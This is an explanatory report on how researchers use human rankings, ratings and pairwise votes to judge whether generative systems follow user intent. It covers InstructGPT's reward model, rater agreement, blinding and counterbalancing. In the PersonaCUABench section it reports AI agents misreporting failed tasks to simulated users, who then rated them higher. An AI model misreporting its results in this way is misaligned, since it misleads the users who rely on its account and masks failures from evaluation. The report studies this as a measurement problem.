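# Human ranking studies of whether generative systems follow a user's intent, and how reliable the rankings are

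## What a ranking study is and why researchers use one

In a ranking study, people order the outputs of several generative systems from best to worst. Generative systems are programs, such as chatbots and image generators, that produce text, images, interface designs or other material on request. Researchers run ranking studies to find out which system serves people best, and AI companies train their systems on the same kind of data. This report covers rankings of how well an output does what the user meant.

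The *intent* is what the user wants from the system, stated or not. The *instruction* is what the user gives the system, which may be typed words (usually called a prompt), a sketch or a photograph. The instruction nearly always leaves out part of the intent. Someone who types "write an invitation to Friday's dinner" probably also wants it short enough to read on a phone and free of made-up details about the restaurant.

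### One study from start to finish

In an invented example, six colleagues, P1 to P6, are planning a farewell dinner and need an invitation. They agree on an instruction and send it to four systems, A, B, C and D, which each produce one invitation. A researcher removes the systems' names, shuffles the four texts and asks each colleague separately to rank them by how well they do what that colleague wanted. The researcher matches the texts to the systems again only after the colleagues have ranked them.

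| Participant | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | B | C | D |
| P2 | A | C | B | D |
| P3 | B | A | C | D |
| P4 | A | B | D | C |
| P5 | B | C | A | D |
| P6 | C | A | B | D |

Everyone except P4 ranks D last. There is less agreement on first place, which three people give to A, two to B and one to C. To combine the rankings into a single order, the researcher can average the places each system received. This average is the system's *mean rank*, and the best possible is 1. System A came 1st, 1st, 2nd, 1st, 3rd and 2nd, which totals 10, so its mean rank is 1.67. B gets 2.00, C gets 2.50 and D gets 3.83. The group's order is therefore A, B, C, D, which only P1 gave.

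Real studies have the same structure but are larger and messier. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had judged language models two years before. Each person typed a prompt, and four models answered it side by side, in random positions and under labels such as "Model A". The person picked a favourite answer, kept talking to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the four conversations. Everyone did this four times, on different kinds of subject. Kirk and colleagues used the rankings to estimate how likely each model was to come first. A model tuned on the person's own earlier ratings was 1.7 times more likely to come first than the off-the-shelf baseline model.

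But participants in that experiment ranked the models "according to your preferences", which covers more than whether a model did what they had asked. People can also prefer an answer because it is friendly or long.

Researchers use anonymous labels and shuffle the outputs so that a method's name or position doesn't influence its ranking. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect what they expected more than how the models performed, and a famous name on an output creates expectations. Position can matter too, if people favour whatever they see first. *HARMONY* (2026), which presents a system that rebuilds a scene from a single photograph, addressed both problems. Its 16 volunteers ranked six unnamed reconstructions by how well they matched the photo, and the letters A to F were reassigned to the methods for every participant and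 scene.

### Ranking, rating and pairwise comparison

A *ranking* orders several outputs from best to worst. P1's ranking is A, B, C, D.

A *rating* scores each output separately. On a scale from 1 to 7, P1 might give A a 6, B and C a 5 each, and D a 1. These scores show that D is far behind and that P1 has little preference between B and C. If P1 had thought all four invitations were poor, the scores might have been 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the ranking could still have been A, B, C, D. A ranking only compares outputs with each other, so the top-ranked output may still be poor.

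In a *pairwise comparison*, a person orders only two outputs. For example, P1 sees A next to B and picks A. Some researchers have people compare every possible pair. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), evaluators made six such comparisons for each prompt and also filled in rating scales.

Whether a study uses rankings or ratings can affect what it detects. Kirk and colleagues compared a model adapted to the individual with one trained on everybody's pooled judgments. They found no significant difference in how often people ranked each model first. On the 0–100 ratings, the individually adapted model scored 1.46 points higher, a tiny but statistically significant difference. Ratings can record small differences between outputs that a ranking leaves out. The usual argument for rankings is that people can often say which of two texts is better without being sure whether the better one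 deserves a 5 or a 6.

### Why ask people at all

A program can check some responses on its own by running code against tests, comparing a sum with the right answer, or counting the paragraphs in a text that was supposed to have two. It cannot check the dinner invitation this way because there is no correct invitation to compare it with.

The difficulty arises in technical work as well as in matters of taste. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that analyse data and write up the results. They point out that two analyses can both reach sound conclusions but differ widely in clarity and in practical use to the person who asked. They therefore let 779 users submit their own data and questions, and collected 2,038 votes comparing pairs of complete reports.

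A second reason is that the instruction leaves out part of the user's intent. The user knows that part, but a checking program can use only the instruction.

Using AI models as judges costs far less than using people. Sun and colleagues tried three language models on 500 of their pairs, and the models' choices clearly reflected different criteria from people's. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the AI judges did on average, and the report with more pages 11.3% more often. The AI judges gave more weight to validation and to consistent numbers. These differences don't clearly show that people judge better, since a longer report isn't necessarily a better one.

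In a closer test, Kirk and colleagues gave a language model each participant's profile and had it play that person. When the simulated user read the four real conversations, it picked the real person's favourite in 40.1% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The person's own ratings, converted into a ranking, gave the same favourite as the ranking they made directly in 68.8% of cases. Combined across all participants, the simulated rankings came close to the human result, although this version of the simulation swapped the top two models. A simulation may therefore be good enough to rank models roughly but still be a poor guide to whether a particular user got what they wanted. The simulator was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current one might well do better.

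### InstructGPT

The best-known use of rankings for this purpose is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. The researchers aimed to make models "act in accordance with the user's intention", including the parts a user leaves unsaid, such as not wanting falsehoods. About 57% of the prompts they worked with called for open-ended writing or brainstorming. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says the company used human feedback because the problems are complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics do not fully capture them.

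The team hired about 40 contractors to write model answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, and to judge outputs. When judging, a contractor saw one prompt and between four and nine outputs, rated each output from 1 to 7, and then ranked the whole set. The team encouraged them to mark ties where two outputs seemed equally good. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were *outside raters*, who had to infer the intent of a user they had never met.

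Ranking many outputs at once is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each output pairs with K − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ranking 4 outputs gives 6 pairs, and ranking 9 gives 36. P1's ranking of four outputs, for instance, puts A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The team had 33,207 prompts for this stage of training, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties.

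However, these pairs are not independent evidence. Once P1 has ranked A over B and B over C, A must also rank over C. Six independent choices could turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking of four outputs.

This caused OpenAI a practical problem. The contractors' rankings served to train a *reward model*, a program that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number, higher for outputs that the contractors would like better. For each pair, training pushes down the quantity

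−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here r_w is the reward model's number for the output the contractor ranked higher, and r_l is its number for the other output. The function σ turns the difference, r_w − r_l, into a probability. If the reward model gives the two outputs 2 and 1, it predicts a chance of about 73% that a person will prefer the first, and the penalty is about 0.31. If it gives both the same number, it predicts 50%, and the penalty rises to 0.69.

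At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one data set. With nine outputs per prompt, each output appeared in eight pairs, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of the contractors' general preferences. The longer preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the fix, which was to keep all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch element so that the model learned from them together. The model became considerably more accurate on new data, and training took less computation because the model had to process each output only once.

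In the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 further to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its outputs to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

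The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Held-out labelers, who supplied none of that data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, even though they had not taken a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" and compare them with the 73 ± 4% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. But two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so the raw percentages somewhat overstate the raters' reliability. To save money, most of the training comparisons were also each labeled by only one contractor, so the data don't show where a second would have disagreed.

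### Rankings in 2026, and what to ask of them

Researchers still use human rankings and pairwise choices to train reward models, as *CSPF* (2026) describes. They now also use them to check AI judges, as in *PixelBench* (2026), for which ten people with professional art backgrounds each ranked outputs for 100 pixel-art tasks. Public leaderboards also use pairwise votes. On the website Arena, visitors type a prompt, vote between two anonymous answers and then learn the models' names, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

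Before trusting these results, a reader needs to know whether the raters were judging outputs against their own intent or a stranger's, and exactly what the researchers asked them. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they judged outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so "best" meant different things within one project. The reader also needs to know how the researchers combined the ranks, because methods other than the mean rank can produce a different winner. Finally, the reader needs to know which raters agreed with each other and whether they were judging the same outputs.

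It also helps to check what a ranking study leaves out and how many people took part. *HARMONY* used only scenes for which all six methods had produced a picture, so a method was not penalized for failing outright on other scenes. The study's 320 rankings, which yield 4,800 pairs, came from only 16 volunteers, who each ranked the pictures for 20 scenes.

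## Whose intent the outputs are judged against

What a ranking can show about intent depends on whose intent it is and how the rater knows it. The six colleagues planning the farewell dinner agreed on an instruction, but they may still have wanted different things from it. P6, who ranked C first, might have cared most about a warm tone, and P1 about getting the time and place across. Each of them knew what they wanted, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to infer a stranger's intent from the prompt alone.

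### What counts as intent

The field has no standard definition of intent. A workable one is everything the user wants from the output when they give the instruction, including what they leave unsaid. A requirement is part of the intent if the user would have said they wanted it, had someone asked at that moment. For example, a user who types "write an invitation to Friday's dinner" probably isn't thinking about parking, but would have said no if asked whether the system should make up parking directions. An invitation with made-up directions therefore goes against their intent.

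One weakness of this test is that a question can create a wish the user didn't have before. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a design tool that turns a user's brief and reference images into an editable plan for a poster or book cover, then asks the user questions about it. One participant said the questions "made me think about what I want" in a part of the design they hadn't considered. The user may have had no intent for that part until the question came up, and where there is no intent, no output can follow it better than another.

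Besides leaving things out, an instruction can get the intent wrong, as when someone types Friday and means Thursday.

A *preference* means liking one output more than another, for any reason. A colleague might prefer a funny invitation without having wanted a funny one.

*Satisfaction* is how pleased the user is with the result. It can change after delivery even when the intent and the output stay the same. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured satisfaction with simulated users. It tested AI agents on 74 tasks they carried out for a user in a web browser, such as ordering food or hiring a freelancer. A language model played the user. It received a personal profile and a full description of the task, then wrote a request in the words such a person might use. The agent saw only the conversation.

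The simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 when the agent reported back. If the task involved changing something on a website, the user rated again after seeing what had actually changed. Where the agent had failed, the average rating dropped from 3.55 to 2.39. Before seeing the changes, the user rated failures higher when the agent misreported them (3.47) than when it reported them accurately (3.13). Satisfaction ratings given at delivery therefore depend partly on whether the user believes the system's account of what it did.

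### What a study can rank against

Raters need something to compare the outputs with, and researchers have four main options.

| Standard | What raters can check | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The written instruction | Whether each output does what the user asked for in words | Everything the user left unsaid |
| A target to reproduce | How close each output comes to something everyone can see | The participant's own wishes |
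| A statement of intent recorded before generation | Whether each output has the features the user listed | Wishes the user didn't list, or formed later |
| The unstated wish of the person present | Whether the output suits the one person who knows | Any outside check, and protection against hindsight |

The written instruction is the easiest standard to share, since every rater can read the same text, but it has to be the instruction the user gave. In *PersonaCUABench*, automated checks scored the agents against the original task description. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending the offer and failed the check, but the user gave it 5 out of 5. Li, Cao and colleagues found 1,230 cases in which a user's reworded request scored lower than the original. In 11.2% of them, the agent had stopped because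 the user asked it to.

Researchers can give participants a target, such as a picture, and ask them to get the system to reproduce it. Everyone then has the same intent, and an outsider can compare each output with the target. The volunteers in *HARMONY* made a similar comparison between reconstructed scenes and a photograph, but the photograph was also the system's input, so nobody had to put it into words. The drawback of a target is that participants want the picture only because a researcher told them to. It is also fully specified, while a real intent often leaves details undecided.

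Hegemann and colleagues had people record their intent in advance. In their first study, 120 people recruited online each came up with three designs. For each design, they wrote a short brief, uploaded four to six reference images and then listed at least four key features the design should have. The image generator received the brief and the images but not the features, which participants later used to score the results. After exclusions, 280 designs remained.

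Hegemann and colleagues then compared the features with the briefs, which stated 49% of them outright and implied another 35%. The remaining 16% contradicted the briefs, were unrelated to them or followed from them only weakly. An outside rater with only the brief would have had little chance of checking for those, though the reference images might have helped with some.

Scores for single features varied about a third more than scores for whole designs, so a good overall score can hide a feature the system missed. But four or five features don't cover anyone's full intent, and writing them down probably made participants think harder about their designs.

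Participants who judge outputs against their own intent know things about it that they would never think to write down, and both *PRISM-X* and the dinner example rely on this. But nobody can check their answers, and they can easily rank by preference rather than intent without noticing. After reading four invitations, they may also believe that they wanted the best one's features all along.

### When the instruction leaves out what matters

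People who ask an AI system to design a screen often use words such as "modern" or "trustworthy". Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* that "trustworthy" could mean blue colours, traditional lettering or more white space. If a user types "trustworthy" with only blue in mind, blue is part of the intent by the definition above. A white-and-grey design with generous spacing then fails the intent, even though it does what the user typed.

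Users find some parts of their intent harder to put into words than others. *From Prompts to Worlds* (Pyae, 2026) studied 24 people as they described 3D environments to a commercial generator. They conveyed theme and atmosphere easily but struggled to specify layout and scale. If raters had judged those environments against the written prompts, they would have had plenty to check on atmosphere but very little on layout, even where users had a specific layout in mind.

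In *PersonaCUABench*, 17.1% of the 1,230 lower-scoring cases lost points only on requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned. The share was 22.9% for simulated older adults and 6.2% for simulated experts, so a study that ranks against the written instruction would miss more of what went wrong for the older users. More often, in 59.9% of the cases, the agent acted on what the user mentioned but still got at least one requirement wrong.

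Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe matched the instruction, but it went against the user's intent if they were vegan all along, whereas it fit what they wanted at the time if they decided on vegan food only after reading it. The conversation looks the same either way, so someone reading it afterwards can't tell which happened. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out feedback of this kind because it wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, but a study of individual intent would need to keep it.

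### When the user changes their mind

For their second study, Hegemann and colleagues recruited 32 people who had a design in mind and excluded one whose answers contradicted each other. Participants worked for up to 15 minutes with either the new tool or an ordinary chat interface, and the researchers then interviewed them. Several users of the new tool said their overall idea had stayed the same while the details became clearer. One described their intentions as "crisper and clearer and narrower".

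Another participant, who had the chat interface, initially wanted a bar on a beach. After the first picture, they decided that a beach bar was neither beautiful nor realistic and "accepted the system's design". By the end, they wanted the design to express a relaxing atmosphere.

The definition sets intent at the moment of the instruction. The first picture apparently departed from what this person wanted then, and their later approval doesn't change that. Any picture they request afterwards should be judged against their new intent. A researcher who collects rankings only at the end must therefore tell participants which intent to use, and must trust them to remember the old one. These interviews show that intent can change within 15 minutes, but they can't show how often it does, because they cover only 31 people describing their own thinking afterwards.

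Hegemann and colleagues also treat the 16% of features with little or no basis in the briefs as a sign of evolving intent. But participants listed those features before they had seen any output, so the figure shows that the briefs were incomplete or that ideas developed during planning, not that outputs changed anyone's mind.

### When the user likes something else better

Suppose participant P3 wanted a plain invitation but loved the rhyming one that system B produced. The rhyming invitation would come first in a ranking by preference, but a ranking by intent should probably place it below a plain one that P3 finds a bit dull.

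That may seem unfair to B, since P3 presumably wanted a plain invitation for a reason, such as getting colleagues to turn up, and the rhyme might do that better. It helps to ask what P3 would have said beforehand. If P3 would have been happy with a good rhyme, plainness wasn't really part of the intent, and B can rank first. If P3 would have said "no rhymes, please", B didn't follow the intent, even if P3 likes it now. Researchers can instead rank outputs against the purpose behind a request, but then they need to tell the raters.

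Some evidence suggests that people do choose attractive outputs over faithful ones. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who typed prompts into a web app and picked the better of two images. PickScore, a scoring model trained on these choices, matched users' choices on new prompts with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for CLIP-H, a general-purpose model of how well images match text. PickScore often gave the more attractive image the higher score, at times at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. Since it predicted users' choices better than CLIP-H did, users probably sometimes chose attractiveness over faithfulness too, though they may not have cared about the details they gave up.

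### First-person raters and outside raters

A *first-person rater* judges outputs made for their own instruction, whereas an outside rater judges outputs made for somebody else's.

Kirstain and colleagues tested how well outsiders can predict which output a user will choose. Friends and colleagues of the research team chose the better image in pairs from the app, and their choices matched the prompt writers' with 68.0% accuracy. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because the scoring gave some credit for ties. The researchers stress that these annotators were "oblivious to the original user's context, idea, and motivation".

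That can't be the whole explanation, because PickScore wasn't given the users' ideas either and did slightly better. People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and favoured the same side only 68.0% of the time. The task was different, but the result suggests that even a perfectly informed outsider would fall well short of 100%.

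Users and outsiders seem to judge chatbot answers similarly. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) collected votes from people who uploaded images, asked about them and chose between two anonymous answers. Doctoral students then judged some of the same pairs. On 100 of these, leaving out ties, the students agreed with the user 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. The students' judgments also ranked the models in an order close to that from users' votes, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order. Outsiders may therefore be good enough for finding out which systems people generally prefer.

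*Chatbot Arena* (2024) found similar results for text. Users and experts agreed on 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons, depending on the expert and the models, while the experts agreed with each other on 79.4% to 89.8%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If they are right, the experts' votes sometimes matched the users' intent better than the users' own votes did, because a person who asks a factual question nearly always wants a correct answer.

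Outsiders can also agree with each other and still differ from the user. In *PersonaCUABench*, two people rated 990 outputs for satisfaction. They saw the conversation, the agent's answer and the user's profile where there was one, but not the full task description. Li, Cao and colleagues compared their ratings with those of the simulated user and of an external AI judge, using a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two people scored 0.37 and 0.44 with the simulated user, which had access to the full need, and 0.52 and 0.60 with the external judge.

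The simulated user's ratings were nevertheless the better guide to whether the agent had succeeded. On information-finding tasks, they correlated at 0.59 with the share of requirements the agent met, compared with 0.33 for the judge's ratings. Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that the annotators and the judge both looked at the conversation from outside, while the simulated user rated against the full need.

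This explanation is incomplete, because the judge had also seen the full task description. It was instructed to assess the agent against what the person said and who they were, so a difference in the question may explain as much as a difference in knowledge. The same language model played both the user and the judge, and no real user took part. The result gives reason not to treat agreement among outsiders as proof that they understood the user, but it can't show how far outsiders would differ from a real one.

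*User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern with real users. A system interviewed people, wrote reviews for them and predicted the ratings they would give. Its predictions were closer to third parties' ratings than to the users' own.

Research on emotions offers an analogy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to submit social media posts they had written (729 in all) and mark which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Six outside readers marked each post in the same way. Agreement between the readers' majority view and the author's own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and racial group matched the author's labels slightly better than those who didn't.

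The study shows that people can read someone's words with care and still miss much of what the writer had in mind. It did not test intent, because the writers weren't asking a system for anything and nobody judged an output. Even the writers' own labels may not record exactly what they felt, since some posts were up to a year old when they labelled them.

### The case for outside raters

First-person raters usually each judge outputs from their own prompt, so if two of them rank the systems differently, the researcher can't easily tell whether the disagreement comes from the raters or the tasks. Outside raters can all judge the same items. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators each rated the same 50 pairs of texts, with the complete task specification and a checklist of requirements in front of them. They didn't know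 which model had written a text or whether the model had received its instructions all at once or in pieces.

Outsiders are also easier to find in large numbers. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) used 428 hired annotators to compare interface designs, with three people judging each pair. Their kappa was 0.525, which the paper describes as moderate. This measures how much the annotators agreed with one another, not whether the person who typed the query would have agreed with them.

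Some researchers try to give outsiders the user's point of view. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of an invented user and judged which of two answers to a coding request served that user better. Under the instructions, correctness was not the criterion. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), annotators assessed other people's conversations as if they were the users themselves. Both methods make the task clearer, but a written description of the user has gaps of its own.

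Outside raters are a reasonable choice when the instruction states most of what the user wants, as in a factual question. For a poster or a 3D scene, the user leaves much of the intent unstated, so the user's own ranking is hard to replace. Recording the user's intent before they see the outputs can guard against hindsight.

The studies that directly compared users' judgments with outsiders' covered only two outputs at a time. They asked which output was better, without separating how well it followed the user's intent from how much the rater liked it. A limited search found no study in which prompt writers and outside raters each ranked the same three or more outputs.

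The dinner example shows why full rankings would help. Suppose P6 alone had written the instruction and P1 was an outside rater. P6's order is C, A, B, D and P1's is A, B, C, D. They agree on four of the six pairs, but P1 puts P6's favourite third. A researcher could then show P1 a statement of intent that P6 had recorded beforehand and ask P1 to rank the outputs again. If reading such statements generally moved outsiders' rankings towards those of the instruction writers, the size of the shift would indicate how much the instructions had left out.

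## How participants are asked to rank

A researcher who wants six colleagues to judge four dinner invitations can ask them to put all four in order, name only their favourites, or choose between two at a time. These formats differ in how much information they yield and how much effort they take.

### Full rankings, top choices and pairwise votes

In a full ranking, the participant gives every output a place. *CAST* (Pang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that transfers the movement in a video to a digital character, even if the character's skeleton differs from that of the figure in the video. Eighteen people each ranked its results against those of two earlier methods, TopoCap and MoCapAnything V2, for 20 animations. The web page required them to use the ranks 1, 2 and 3 exactly once each, so ties weren't possible. They took 580 seconds on average, or about 29 seconds per ranking.

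Each ranking of three outputs gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 360 rankings contain 1,080. A full ranking also includes the second and last places. TopoCap came first in 19.7% of rankings and MoCapAnything V2 in 16.9%, but TopoCap had the slightly worse mean rank, 2.26 against 2.21. These figures imply that TopoCap came last about 46% of the time and MoCapAnything V2 about 38%. If Pang and colleagues had asked only for favourites, TopoCap would have looked like the second-best method, and the results would not have shown how often people put it last. The gap in mean rank is too small to show that TopoCap was the worst.

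When ties are forbidden, a participant who sees no difference between outputs still has to rank one above the other, and the researcher can't tell that arbitrary order from a firm preference. Over many participants, arbitrary choices should roughly cancel out, as long as nothing else, such as position on the screen, biases them in the same direction. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, could mark ties.

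Participants can also name just their first and second choices. *LegoUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this format to test its tool, which designs a screen in stages and lets the user correct each stage. For each of three prompts, 15 people viewed interfaces from LegoUI, the chatbot Claude and three commercial design tools (Bolt, Lovable and Vercel v0), one at a time. They rated every interface and then picked their top two for each prompt. LegoUI received 23 of the 45 first choices and 13 second choices, Claude 11 and 13, and Bolt 5 and 7.

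When participants pick only a first and second choice from five outputs, they settle seven of the ten pairs. The favourite beats the other four, and the runner-up beats the remaining three. The order of those three stays unknown, so a tool that everyone considered third-best would look the same as one that everyone considered worst. But participants don't have to sort outputs they dislike, which can be tedious and matters little if the researcher only wants to find the winner.

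The third format is the pairwise vote. In *PICABench* (2025), a benchmark for image-editing systems, people chose which of two edited images "more closely matches the editing instruction". Each vote is simple because the participant has only two images to keep in mind, but it compares only one pair. Comparing every pair takes six votes for four outputs, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty.

Pairwise votes can also contradict each other, as when a person chooses A over B, B over C, and then C over A. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings in pairs and found such contradictions in 0.10% to 4.47% of sets of three paintings, depending on the expert. A full ranking can't contain this kind of contradiction, which makes it easier to use but hides any uncertainty behind it.

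For the dinner invitations, P4's answers in the different formats would be as follows.

| What the researcher asks for | P4's answer | Pairs settled, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A, B, D, C | 6 |
| First and second choice | A, B | 5 |
| First choice only | A | 3 |
| One vote between A and B | A | 1 |

Asking for only the top two choices loses just one pair here, but that pair is the only difference between P4's ranking and P1's. The two answers would look identical, hiding the fact that P4 is the only colleague who didn't put D last. The loss grows with the number of outputs. With nine, the top two choices settle only 15 of 36 pairs.

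### Hiding names and shuffling positions

*Blinding* means hiding which system produced each output. Pang and colleagues reassigned the systems' letters for every animation, so that a participant who liked "A" on the first couldn't use the letter to find the same system on the second.

Blinding can't hide a system's style, so a participant who uses one of the systems every day may recognise its output. Researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they thought they recognised any of the systems.

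A model's position on the screen can also affect its rank. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues placed four models in random positions, so if position had no effect, each position would have held the top-ranked model about 25% of the time. The first three came close, at 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1%, but the fourth reached 28.6%. Because placement was random, no model benefited much from the fourth position.

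AI judges had a much stronger order bias than the human participants, in the opposite direction. When GPT-4o simulated the participants and read their real conversations, it ranked the model it read first as best in 33.8% of cases and the model it read last as best in 15.0%. When it held its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. A fixed order would have slightly distorted the human rankings and could have determined the simulated ones.

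Random placement evens out positions only in the long run. With six participants, A could easily come first on the screen for four of them. *Counterbalancing* avoids this by planning the orders in advance. For four invitations, a researcher could use these four orders equally often:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each invitation then appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. Balancing what comes just before each invitation matters when people read them one after another, since a mediocre invitation may seem better just after a terrible one. The plan needs a multiple of four participants, so the researcher would have to find two more colleagues.

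Counterbalancing also helps when participants can't do every task with every system. In a later part of the *LegoUI* study, people edited interfaces with three systems, using a different prompt for each. Zhou and colleagues divided the participants into three groups so that each prompt appeared equally often with each system. Otherwise, the system with the easiest prompt would have had an advantage.

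Pang and colleagues showed the animations in two blocks and shuffled the order only within each block. Everyone first saw ten animations in which the character had the same skeleton as the figure in the video, and then ten in which the skeletons differed. This order doesn't favour any of the three methods, because participants compared all three on every animation. But it makes the two blocks harder to compare, since participants may have been more tired, or more practised, in the second.

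### What the question asks

Even a carefully blinded ranking reveals little about intent if participants are asked about something else. Pang and colleagues asked participants to rank results by "overall quality", considering whether each result matched the original motion, whether it looked natural, and how bad any jitter or other visual faults were. Participants decided for themselves how much weight to give each criterion, so two people could rank a smooth animation of the wrong movement and a jerky animation of the right one in opposite orders.

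The question in *PICABench* is closer to the subject of this report because it mentions the instruction, which gives participants a reason to reject a prettier picture that ignores the requested edit. Taken literally, though, the question doesn't cover anything the user intended but didn't say.

Zhou and colleagues asked participants which interfaces they preferred and had them rate "intent alignment" separately from qualities such as visual coherence and usability. LegoUI came first on both preference and intent alignment. The separate ratings would have shown if participants had preferred a different tool from the one they rated highest on intent alignment. The researchers supplied the prompts, so the participants were outside raters of someone else's intent.

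*PRISM-X* gives some idea of how much the wording of the question affects people's choices. Participants read four replies to their own prompt, then chose the one they liked most and, separately, the one that felt most personalised to them. They chose the same reply both times in 79.4% of cases. Some of the differences in the remaining fifth may be due to inconsistency rather than the wording.

Researchers who want a ranking by intent could ask people, "How well does each output do what you wanted when you wrote your instruction?" It helps to tell participants to go by what they wanted then, even if they now prefer something else. Some will still be swayed by taste, though this wording doesn't encourage it.

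### PRISM-X in full

*PRISM-X* contains the most thorough comparison of ways of asking. In it, 530 people each talked to four hidden models at once. The first was an off-the-shelf version of Meta's language model Llama. Kirk and colleagues trained the second further on judgments pooled from everyone in their earlier study, and also adapted the third to the individual participant. The fourth was a Llama model given a written description of the participant with every request. Some descriptions gave only facts such as age and employment, while others also summarised the person's past preferences.

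The conversations covered four domains in random order: anything the participants liked, something important to them or their values, something controversial in their community, and their emotional wellbeing. The models received new labels and positions for each domain.

Participants' choice of a favourite after the opening replies provides the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because all four models had answered the same prompt. After that, the conversations diverged, and participants decided which model to address and how often.

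Participants then ranked the four conversations by preference and by how personalised each model seemed. After ranking, they rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on preference, engagement and personalisation. The preference scale ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Finally, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, from $0 to $10. The researchers told participants that they would pick one model at random and sell a subscription at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. This rule rewards honest answers because a bid determines whether someone gets the subscription but not what they pay. The researchers explained afterwards that no subscriptions were available.

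*PRISM-X* took participants 52 minutes on average and produced four preference rankings per person, while Pang and colleagues' participants made 20 rankings in under ten minutes. The difference is largely because *PRISM-X* had people judge their own conversations, although it also asked far more questions about each one.

Participants ranked by preference rather than by whether the models followed instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about how to ask people to rank than about which model best followed users' intent.

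The methods of asking agreed better for the group as a whole than for individual participants. Across the group, first choices, final rankings, preference ratings and subscription bids all put the models in the same order, with the individually adapted model first, followed by the one trained on pooled judgments, the off-the-shelf model and the one with a written description.

Individuals were much less consistent. For a given person and domain, the same model came first under an average of 65% of the methods. Ratings and subscription bids agreed most often, in 72.3% of cases, perhaps because participants gave both by moving a slider for each model.

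Kirk and colleagues also looked at behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first after reading the opening replies and how much they typed to each. These signals matched people's stated favourites in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. A person may write more to a model because they enjoy the conversation or because it keeps misunderstanding them. Researchers who use such signals instead of asking would often get a person's favourite wrong.

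### Kendall's tau and self-consistency

*Self-consistency* is how far one person gives the same order when asked again or in another way. A common measure of it is *Kendall's tau*, which compares two orders of the same items pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Two identical orders give 1 and two exactly opposite orders give −1. Random orders average 0.

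Suppose P3, who ranked the invitations B, A, C, D, also rates them on a scale from 1 to 7. P3 gives B a 6, C a 5, A a 4 and D a 2, so the order by rating is B, C, A, D. Only A and C have swapped, and the other five of the six pairs are in the same order both times. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Tau gives every pair equal weight. If P3 had swapped the top two instead, tau would still be 0.67, but the favourite would have changed. Reporting how often the first choice stays the same is therefore also useful.

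*PRISM-X* compared participants' direct rankings with rankings derived from their own preference ratings. The mean tau was 0.57, and the two rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of cases. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.57 means that about 4.7 of the six pairs were in the same order, compared with three by chance.

In nearly a third of cases, the favourite changed between the ranking and the ratings, which is fairly modest agreement given that participants rated the same conversations within minutes of ranking them. Many of these people may have liked two models almost equally, so a small movement of a slider could reverse their order. In a survey afterwards, 71% of participants agreed that they could tell the models apart. The others may have been ranking conversations that seemed much the same to them.

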